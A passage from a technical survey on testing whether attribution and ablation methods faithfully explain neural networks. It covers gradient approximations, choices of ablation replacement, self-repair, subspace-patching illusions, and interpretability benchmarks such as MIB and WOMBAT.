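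Zhang and Wang discuss three methods that modify the gradient or the path:

- AtP* (Kramár and colleagues, 2024) handles the softmax separately when it estimates the effects of queries and keys. It also drops some gradient contributions, to stop effects with opposite signs from cancelling.
- GIM (Edin and colleagues, 2026) changes the backward pass through the softmax to remove the part that represents other tokens taking over the attention.
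- EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to edges. It moves all the activations together from one prompt's values to the other's, so the number of backward passes depends on the number of points and not on the number of edges.

On Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 4.4% on attention heads. AtP* reduced this to 2.9%, GIM to 2.6%, and the one-step Hessian correction to 1.0%. AtP* and GIM hardly helped for neurons' inputs. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Zhang and Wang were testing competitors to their own method and had to rebuild AtP* from its published description.

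On the five most important heads, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. This doesn't necessarily count against GIM, because the tests patched one head at a time. In the example above, when only one token changes, the other makes up for it. A method that ignores this compensation should overestimate the effects of single patches, but it may be better at finding all the parts of a circuit. Zhang and Wang likewise note that GIM was designed for judging whole circuits.

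EAP-IG is fast, taking 4.9 seconds to score about 32,000 edges in GPT-2, compared with 1.6 seconds for edge attribution patching. But because it changes all components at once, its scores include interactions between them. Even with unlimited steps, the scores wouldn't converge to the effects of patching one edge at a time.

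## Does an ablation measure a component's true contribution?

An ablation measures the effect that gradient methods only estimate, but the result depends on what replaces the component's output, because the rest of the model computes with the replacement.

### What to put in a component's place

A transformer has no value that marks a component as absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero, the obvious candidate, to be neutral for the model.

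Suppose a component outputs 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, for an average of 5. The rest of the model subtracts 5 to get a logit for the answer "True". On a true statement the logit is 1, and the effect of removing the component depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | Value | Change in logit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | What if the component wrote nothing at all? |
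| Mean over many inputs | 5 | −1 | What if it stopped responding to the input? |
| Resampled from a random input | 6 or 4 | 0 or −2 | What if it responded to some other input? |
| Counterfactual, from a matched false statement | 4 | −2 | What if it responded as though this one fact were different? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the gap between the first two rows. Zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Here the average accounts for 5 of the 6 points, although it is the same on every prompt and so carries no information about whether the statement is true.

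Zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results in models whose activations average close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most closely tied to each of many grammatical rules, once with zeros and once with means. In five of seven language models, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, which is used in much of the research on circuits and whose average activations are often far from zero.

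Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input that later components need, or it can "spoof" them by inserting false information. Only the deletion shows how much the model needs the component. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activation with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

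$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl[\text{loss between the outputs with the activation set to } a \text{ and the original outputs}\bigr].$$

Replacing a component's output with a constant removes all its information about the current input. If zero, mean or resample ablation does more damage than replacement with $a^*$, the excess must come from spoofing.

For the median component in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from those three methods was excess. It did 89% as much damage as counterfactual ablation, which keeps most of the prompt unchanged and so creates fewer contradictions. Counterfactual ablation also ranked the components in nearly the same order as optimal ablation (rank correlation 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation),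 but it requires a suitable second prompt for every input.

The choice of replacement values matters more when a test replaces nearly all components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that its method identified as important for a prediction. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when zeros replaced the other components, but in 3% when resampled values did. When the test instead removed the important components, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven percentage points.

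### Replacements the model never met

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation can put a model into a combination of activations that no input would produce. In the example above, the component never outputs 0 or its mean of 5. The component does produce resampled values, but they may conflict with the model's other activations, as when one attention head signals French text while every other component signals English. The model was not trained on such states, so it may not respond sensibly to them.

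Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address this by changing the training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in text in which a special mask token has replaced some of the words, so an input with a missing word is a familiar state. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated set of interventions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the measured effects of the interventions to within a chosen tolerance.
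- Validity: the interventions produce states that the model met in training, or that its training explicitly prepared it for.

Agreement is close to what this report calls faithfulness. Validity is an extra requirement on the test, because without it, scores could correctly predict how a model behaves in states that never occur in normal use.

Steerling-8B also computes its logits as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Only a linear layer follows that sum, so the concept scores exactly predict the effect of removing a concept's contribution there. The case for the input scores is weaker. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the drop in the logit when the mask token replaces it, but they compute integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. Training includes only the two ends of the path from mask to word, not the blends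 in between, although they describe the path as passing through states the model was trained on. Integrated gradients also need not match the effect of masking a single word. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts and do not test whether the two match.

Even a valid removal can understate how much a model relied on a word. A model trained to fill in gaps will often guess a masked word from its neighbours, so masking a predictable word may change the output little even if the model was using it. Steerling-8B's training covers masked words and edits to concepts, but not zeroed attention heads.

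### When later components respond

Later components can still respond to an ablation when the replacement is more natural. McGrath and colleagues named one such response the Hydra effect. They ablated each layer of their Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, using activations from 15 other prompts as replacements. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less after the ablation. The responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

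Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair for a single attention head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Direct logit attribution gives the head 0.5 and ablation gives it 0.2. Both values are correct because they measure different effects, and only ablation includes the responses of later components.

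Measured self-repair can be positive even when nothing was repaired. In the earlier example, where component A adds 4 to a logit and B subtracts half of A's output, ablating A gives a self-repair of 2, although B follows the same rule throughout. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure" because B was erasing part of A's contribution and has nothing to erase once A is ablated.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple networks in which ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged. In one, a later component always cancels whatever the first adds, so the output is zero either way. In the other, the first component produces the whole output, and a later component supplies the same value only if the first is missing. The ablation therefore cannot distinguish a component whose effect is cancelled from one that produces the whole output. They leave open whether the credit in the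 second case should go to the component that produced the output or to the backup that would have replaced it.

Some self-repair doesn't involve any later head or MLP. Let $S$ be the final normalisation factor before an ablation and $S'$ the factor afterwards. If no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

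Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation scales up what remains. If the logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5, multiplying the remaining 9.5 by a ratio of 1.02 means the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, this ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as only a rough indication.

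On a million tokens of ordinary text, self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They also think it does limited harm to the search for circuits, since a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out after partial compensation.

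### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single mechanism after all, but ordinary ablations are too crude to reveal it. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with another that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer.

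They place every replacement of the core's activation on a common scale. If the activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the original value in place, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. In the example with activations of 6 and 4, zero ablation has a dose of −5, so it replaces the signal for "True" with a signal for "False" five times the normal strength. Mean ablation, which uses a value of 5, has a dose of 0 for that pair. But for a pair with activations of 5.6 and 5.4, the same mean gives a dose of −5. Using one ablation method throughout may therefore apply a different dose to every prompt.

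Ahmad and colleagues then chose the doses themselves and measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons and other directions in the weights) contributed to the right answer. If a unit were a backup that switched on when the core failed, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions mostly followed straight lines:

$$\text{contribution}(\lambda) = \text{constant} + \gamma\lambda .$$

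The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the units, and negative for 52 of those. They call units with negative slopes counterweights. For instance, one neuron in Gemma 2 went from lowering the right answer's lead by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed. On this account, the counterweight works the same way before and after the ablation, like component B above.

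Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The weights alone also partly predicted the size of each unit's slope. That size had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely the core's output vector matched the weights with which the unit reads the residual stream, though the match didn't predict the slope's sign. A formula based on the weights can therefore indicate which units are likely to respond to an ablation before anyone runs it.

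The evidence is good for this task but doesn't yet support a general law. The 68 units had nonzero slopes, which is a weaker finding than 68 straight lines. All 81 units had output weights that promote or suppress words about truth. The lines hold only for doses between −1 and 1, and zero ablation can fall well outside that range. Most ordinary text has no matched partner with the opposite answer, so the dose can't be calculated, and the study can't show that uneven doses caused the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

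### Finding backups with a second ablation

If a component matters only when another is missing, ablating it in the intact model has no effect, as in the redundancy example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

Their method, CoAx, ablates each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$ of other components. The score is the growth in the effect:

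$$\text{score}_u = E(\text{ablating } u \text{ after removing } S) - E(\text{ablating } u \text{ alone}).$$

$E$ measures the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. A component that is equally important in both conditions scores zero. The growth reflects every interaction between $u$ and the removed set, including those among three or more components, without measuring each one separately.

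The main test used the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Ablating its three main name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance:

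| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching in the intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP* in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx, the difference between the two ablations | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the figure rose to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the explanation.

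The difference between AtP* scores computed before and after the removal also reached 0.938. A gradient estimate was nearly as good as real ablations once it measured the right quantity, so approximation error explains little of the poor results in the intact model.

This comparison somewhat favours CoAx, because researchers originally identified the backups by ablating the name movers and seeing which heads changed. Gong and colleagues also ran a more convincing test that doesn't rely on those labels. They removed the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs so that these heads couldn't respond. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead.

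The results for other mechanisms are much weaker. The scores had a positive rank correlation with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs someone to supply the first set of components to remove.

The "dormant" heads in GPT-2 were already adding 0.57 before the ablation, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' claim that compensation comes from connections that are always active. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. But "counterweight" is a misleading name for some of these cases, because a head that adds a little when the name movers work and more when they don't has a negative slope even though it supports the correct answer throughout.

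### A patch that opens a new route

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant, and patching part of a component can do the opposite. Researchers often suspect that a feature corresponds to one direction in a component's activations, so they test this by replacing only the activation along that direction with its value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the model's output as expected even though the model doesn't normally use the direction.

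Their smallest example is a linear network with three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The output equals the input, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, so it has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output but is inactive, meaning it is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch from $x' = 5$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would have no effect, because the output ignores $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero on both inputs. The combined patch changes the output because it transfers some of the variation in $h_1$ to $h_2$, activating a path that the network never uses.

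MLPs in transformers have plenty of room for this. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode which of two names came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

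| What they patched | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |
| The whole MLP | −8% |

The last row is the strongest evidence of an illusion. If this MLP had normally carried the information, replacing all of its activations should have worked at least as well as replacing one direction. By contrast, removing the disconnected part of a direction in the residual stream only reduced the direction's effect from 140.7% to 127.5%.

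In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in disconnected directions as well as connected ones, so a direction that the model really uses will often have a disconnected part. They apply the test to $h_3$, the one direction in the toy network that everyone agrees is genuine, and calculate that the patch keeps only 20% of its effect without its disconnected part, so the test would reject $h_3$.

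That calculation depends on the vector's length. Removing the disconnected part leaves a shorter vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues patch along it without restoring its length to 1. If the length is restored, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, the hidden units change by (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is again 5, so $h_3$ passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because every connected direction in this network has the same connected part. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to separate the two directions, and it doesn't support either side.

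Wu and colleagues have a better point about the real model. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this task, so one that removes almost half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Both sides accept the measured effect but disagree about whether it shows where the model stores the information in an ordinary run. Patching the whole MLP is more informative on that question.

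### What the measurement is true of

The name movers in GPT-2 small show why an ablation can't measure a single "true contribution" for a component. Ablating the three heads lowers the correct name's lead by 0.28, but the same ablation lowers it by about 0.85 if the eight backup heads are held at their original outputs. The 0.28 figure is the right one for predicting how the model will perform without the three heads, while 0.85 is closer to what they contribute in the intact model. Both figures would change with a different replacement value or set of prompts.

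An ablation is the truth about one intervention: this replacement, on this input, with everything else free to respond.

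## How is faithfulness tested, and what does each benchmark leave out?

To test an attribution, researchers have to compare it with something they already trust. Some use the model's output after they remove part of the input. Others build a network whose mechanism they know, or check whether a circuit can do a task on its own. A few compare attributions with real-world causes. These tests often rank the same methods differently, and most favor one family of methods.

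### Removing words and keeping them

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues released in 2020, made two versions of the remove-and-keep test standard for text. Let $r$ be the top-scored words of an input $x$, and $f$ the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone}).$$

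A good attribution has a high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a low sufficiency.

Either number is hard to interpret alone, because deleting most of a sentence can change the output whichever words remain. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, deal with this by comparing the chosen words with random ones. They first rescale sufficiency:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{f(r \text{ alone}) - f(\text{empty})}{f(x) - f(\text{empty})} .$$

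In their example, a model is 78% confident that a film review is positive, 72% confident when given only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% confident when given no words. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of two words. If the chosen words beat 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest attention weights or the largest gradients. They removed the other tokens in two ways. One was deletion, and the other, which they call retrieval infill, replaced them with text from other examples. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another:

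| Scores | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

With deletion, attention looks slightly better than the gradient. With infill, attention does worse than random words, while the gradient hardly changes. The 44-point gap is extreme, as the median gap for attention on short texts was only 1.7 points. On long film reviews the difference usually goes the other way, and the same model's win rate for attention rises from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with infill.

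Basu and Chakraborty argue that the comparison with random words cancels the effect of unnatural inputs, because the random sets produce unnatural inputs too. Their table suggests that it cancels only part of the effect, because both columns include the random comparison and still give conflicting results for attention.

Another of their headline results is that nearly a third of the English set-ups (18 of 56) did worse than random under deletion. Of those 18, 14 used gradients. But only two of the 18 had win rates below 40%, and because ties count as losses, even random scores should come out slightly below 50% on short sentences. Most of the 18 therefore look no better than chance. Some failures in other languages were clearer, such as a win rate of 15.8% for GPT-2's attention weights on French reviews.

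Results also depend on how many tokens the test keeps and how the prompt is worded. On German text, attention did worse than the gradient for GPT-2 when the test kept 10% of the tokens (47.2% against 54.5%), but much better when it kept half of them (66.6% against 42.0%). On e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three wordings of the prompt. A single faithfulness score for "gradients" or "attention" would hide these differences. Retention measures only what happens when the chosen words are kept, so a high win rate doesn't show that removing them would damage the model's output.

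One proposed remedy, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model on inputs with missing parts before testing it. The altered inputs then resemble its training data, but the tested model differs slightly from the one being explained.

### Equal scores for different explanations

Two attributions can also pass the same test equally well but give different reasons for a decision. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, studied neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing one customer at a time. The routes must satisfy the vehicle's capacity, the customers' time windows and other constraints. Afifi applied the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to six versions of the solver, perturbed the customer with the highest score, and counted how often the solver's next choice changed.

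With gradient scores, it changed in 46% to 52% of steps. Averaged over the six solvers, the three methods were within 0.02 of each other, but they highlighted different constraints. For the solvers with a plain attention encoder, the gradient put about 60% of its attribution on capacity and demand, while integrated gradients put more than 40% on time windows. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to features describing the state of the route so far.

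Afifi concludes that the methods are equally faithful, but the test supports a narrower conclusion because it perturbs a customer's demand, location and time window together. It can show whether an attribution identified an influential customer, but not whether it identified which of that customer's attributes mattered. Settling the disagreement would require changing only the demand, then only the time window, to see which one changes the route.

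### Networks with a known mechanism

When an attribution on a trained network looks strange, the method may be wrong or the network may be doing something strange. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by building the network themselves. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, from 2024, instead trains small transformers to follow a given program. The training swaps internal activations between inputs and penalises the network when its output differs from what the program would produce under the same swap. It also trains the components outside the planned circuit to have no effect. A good attribution should rank the planted connections above the others.

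In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects one motif, a particular group of atoms in a molecule. The network passes messages between bonded atoms for a few rounds, then outputs 1 if it has found the motif and 0 if not. The researchers tested each network on more than 5 million molecules without its motif and on molecules with it, and found no errors.

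They treat the atoms of the motif as the correct answer. For each method, they measure the probability that a motif atom gets a higher score than another atom in the same molecule, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Average over 14 networks |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.999 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.989 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.536 |
| Gradient | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.500 |

The two plain gradient methods fail because the output is flat once the network has found the motif. In versions that Matuszek and colleagues built with no upper limit on the output, gradient times input scored 0.971. The motifs and classifications were the same, so the difference between a near-perfect score and chance is due only to the choice of output layer.

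GNNExplainer also did badly in the water-treatment test, but the network could have been at fault there, whereas here it can't be. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on one molecule, and none produced a correct explanation.

### How integrated gradients goes wrong, step by step

Integrated gradients makes few errors on these networks, and because people chose every weight, Matuszek and colleagues could trace the errors to their source. The clearest case is a motif that includes a nitrogen atom with three carbon neighbours. In some molecules the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour, which isn't part of the motif. The network handles these molecules with a separate neuron that detects four carbons:

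$$C = \text{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4 - 3) .$$

Each message $m$ is a product of three numbers, which describe the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond between them. In a real molecule with four such neighbours, all these numbers are 1, so $C$ is 1. Removing the fourth carbon reduces $C$ to 0, but another neuron takes over and the network still detects the motif, so the fourth carbon should get no credit.

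Integrated gradients starts from a baseline of zeros and scales everything up together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, each message is $\alpha^3$, so

$$C = \text{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3),$$

which becomes positive when $\alpha$ passes 0.91. From then on, a slight increase in any of the four carbons raises $C$, and the increase passes through three later features to the output. The gradient for the fourth carbon stays at zero for most of the path, starts to spike at about $\alpha = 0.96$ and peaks at about 0.98. Integrated gradients adds up the spike and, in one molecule, ranks the fourth carbon above two atoms that belong to the motif. It failed to rank the atoms perfectly in about 15% of the molecules with this motif.

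Every gradient in this calculation is correct, but the path runs through molecules whose atoms are 98% present. No chemist would give the network such inputs, and it behaves oddly on them. Its output is 1 when the fourth carbon is fully present or fully absent, but drops to 0 at some strengths in between.

Matuszek and colleagues used this weakness to design a network for which integrated gradients gives misleading attributions. They took a network that detects a motif of three atoms and added layers that pass along the message "this atom has a neighbour". That is true of nearly every atom in a real molecule, so the extra layers changed none of the classifications on a million test molecules. But the share of molecules whose atoms integrated gradients ranked perfectly fell from 100% to 7.6%.

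Implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function get the same scores, doesn't apply here. The two networks agree on real molecules but not on the scaled-down ones along the path, so they compute different functions. The axiom therefore gives very little protection to someone who cares only about real molecules.

### Do built networks resemble trained ones?

The molecular networks show that integrated gradients can fail in this way. Matuszek and colleagues leave open how often this happens in trained networks, and they warn against using their tests to rank methods.

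The results depend heavily on who built the network and how. One more network uses a standard type of graph layer to detect molecules containing both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen). On this network, integrated gradients scored only 0.708, and none of the seven methods exceeded 0.79. This is partly because the builders represented oxygen by a vector of zeros. A present oxygen atom therefore looks the same as a missing one, so integrated gradients has to give it a score of zero.

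Hand-built networks are also simpler than trained ones, since each neuron has a single function, unlike many neurons in language models. InterpBench's networks are more realistic because their weights come from training, but that training is designed to stop anything outside the planned circuit from affecting the output. This removes the backup heads and other redundancy that make attribution hard in GPT-2. A method that fails on these networks has a real weakness, but success on them is only modest evidence that it will work on an ordinary trained network. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a trained network small enough that they can measure the effect of every intervention, as they have with a model of the fly's visual system.

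Even in a built network, where we know which parts the network uses, the "correct" scores depend on how we choose to divide credit among those parts. If a molecule contains the same motif twice, single removal gives every atom a score of zero, as in the redundancy example. Those zeros accurately predict the effect of removing each atom alone, but Matuszek and colleagues count the atoms of both copies as important, so single removal would fail their test.

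### Circuits that have to run on their own

Other tests use trained language models and check whether the top-scored components can do the task without the rest. Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced the most widely used, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in *MIB* (2025). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's design and the results of a competition based on it.

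The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model is right at least 75% of the time. A second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular concept.

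For each combination, a method scores the connections between components, and the benchmark builds nine circuits from the top-scored ones, containing 0.1% to 50% of the connections. Everything outside a circuit takes its activations from a counterfactual prompt, one that would lead to a different answer. The benchmark then computes $\text{Faith}(k)$, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections recovers. Two numbers summarise the curve:

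$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{Faith}(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \bigl|1 - \text{Faith}(k)\bigr|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) should be low. The two differ when a circuit overshoots, meaning it prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If $\text{Faith}(k)$ is 1.5 for half of the sizes and 0.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, which is fairly good, but CMD is 0.5.

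In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a method called MAttr had a higher CPR than the paper's own method, mostly because of overshoot. On CMD, the paper's method averaged about 0.24 over twelve combinations, against about 0.92 for MAttr. Overshoot may be acceptable if the goal is a circuit that does the task well, but CMD is the better metric for explaining the model, because a circuit that leaves out the components opposing the answer omits part of what the model does.

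Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, won the competition on CPR with an entry that averaged the scores of three existing methods and one of their own. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. These two numbers must come from different circuits, because a curve that averages 2.43 is on average at least 1.43 away from 1. They therefore don't show that one circuit does well on both measures.

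Parts of the benchmark leave little room for improvement. The best CMD scores on the indirect-object task were 0.01 to 0.02 for every model except Gemma, which scored 0.03. There was more room on the harder science questions with Llama, where the best score was 0.18. The leaderboard remains open, and Mueller and colleagues plan to keep extending the benchmark.

The benchmark uses counterfactual activations throughout, which helps methods that rely on the same activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, edge attribution patching had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 when its estimates used counterfactual activations and 0.29 when they used averages. The order was reversed on the benchmark's InterpBench network, which has a planted circuit. There, the version with averages scored 0.78 and the counterfactual version 0.73, on a measure where higher is better. The two measures are different,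 so the reversal doesn't prove that planted circuits are misleading, but it is a reason not to choose a method based on them alone.

CMD also seems to underweight the smallest circuits. Random rankings had a CMD of about 0.7 to 0.75. A curve that stays at zero until the circuit contains half the connections, then rises in a straight line to 1, gives exactly 0.75. This suggests that each percentage point of circuit size counts equally. If so, the five smallest circuits, with at most 2% of the connections, determine only about 2% of the score, although they are the only ones a person could hope to read.

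The benchmark also scores large components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that these are attention heads and whole MLPs, which are much coarser than the neurons it studies elsewhere. A method could therefore find the right MLP but be wrong about which neurons in it matter. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that such benchmarks test only whether a method finds a circuit, and proposes a benchmark, built on InterpBench, that tests explanations of what the components do.

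### How certain is the measured score?

The multiple-choice task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has only 50 questions in each of its two test sets, which raises the question of how far a score might change with different questions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers guarantees for any score that lies between 0 and 1. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, then samples from them at random. After $n$ samples, the average is within

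$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. At 95% confidence, 50 samples guarantee an error of no more than 0.19, and an error of 0.05 takes 738 samples.

This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes $n$ in advance. People usually look at the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky streak. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, so the guarantee holds whenever the researcher stops. At 2,000 samples, the simplest version allows an error of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the fixed-size formula. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced this to about 0.005 in tests on GPT-2.

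In those tests, Asiaee ran GPT-2 on a corrupted prompt from the indirect-object task, restored the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads from the original prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance returned. The average recovery was between 95.9% and 97.2%. The adaptive version needed about 100 runs to certify that each set of heads recovers at least 90%.

The certificate is valid, but it shows only that the three heads in the circuit carry the answer, not that they can compute it without the other heads. They are name movers, which act late in the model, so their restored activations already contain the results of all the earlier heads' computation on the original prompt. The score also caps recovery at 100%, which hides the overshoot that CMD was designed to detect.

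A guarantee also applies only to the interventions that the researcher declared. Asiaee compressed a digit classifier's second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 and swapped the values of random units with those from another image. The compressed and original networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, and we can't determine by sampling which kind of swap we should care about. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from choosing the right quantity to estimate.

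### Two cheap checks

Completeness is the easiest property to check, because it takes only a sum, and also the easiest to satisfy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the completeness of integrated gradients is a theorem about the method, which holds for every model and dataset. Passing the check therefore gives no information about the model. Any other method can be made to pass by dividing the shortfall equally among the inputs, even if the scores are random numbers. Failing the check is more informative, because it indicates too few steps in integrated gradients and credit lost to bias terms in relevance propagation.

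The other check, which Adebayo and colleagues popularised in 2018, replaces the trained weights with random ones, which should change the attributions. This is the check that the αβ-rule's maps partly failed. But a method can pass and still be useless. If we reverse the sign of every score in a good attribution, the result is misleading but depends on the weights just as much as before.

Afifi uses a variant that compares how often perturbing the top-scored customer changes the decisions of trained and random networks. With graph encoders, perturbing that customer changed the trained networks' decisions about four times as often as those of their random copies, but with the plain attention encoder the ratio was only 1.7. Afifi infers that part of the attribution for the attention encoder comes from the architecture rather than from learning. This inference is weak because a faithful attribution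 should also find the customer that matters most to a random network. A low ratio could mean that the random network's decisions are easy to change.

### Testing against the world

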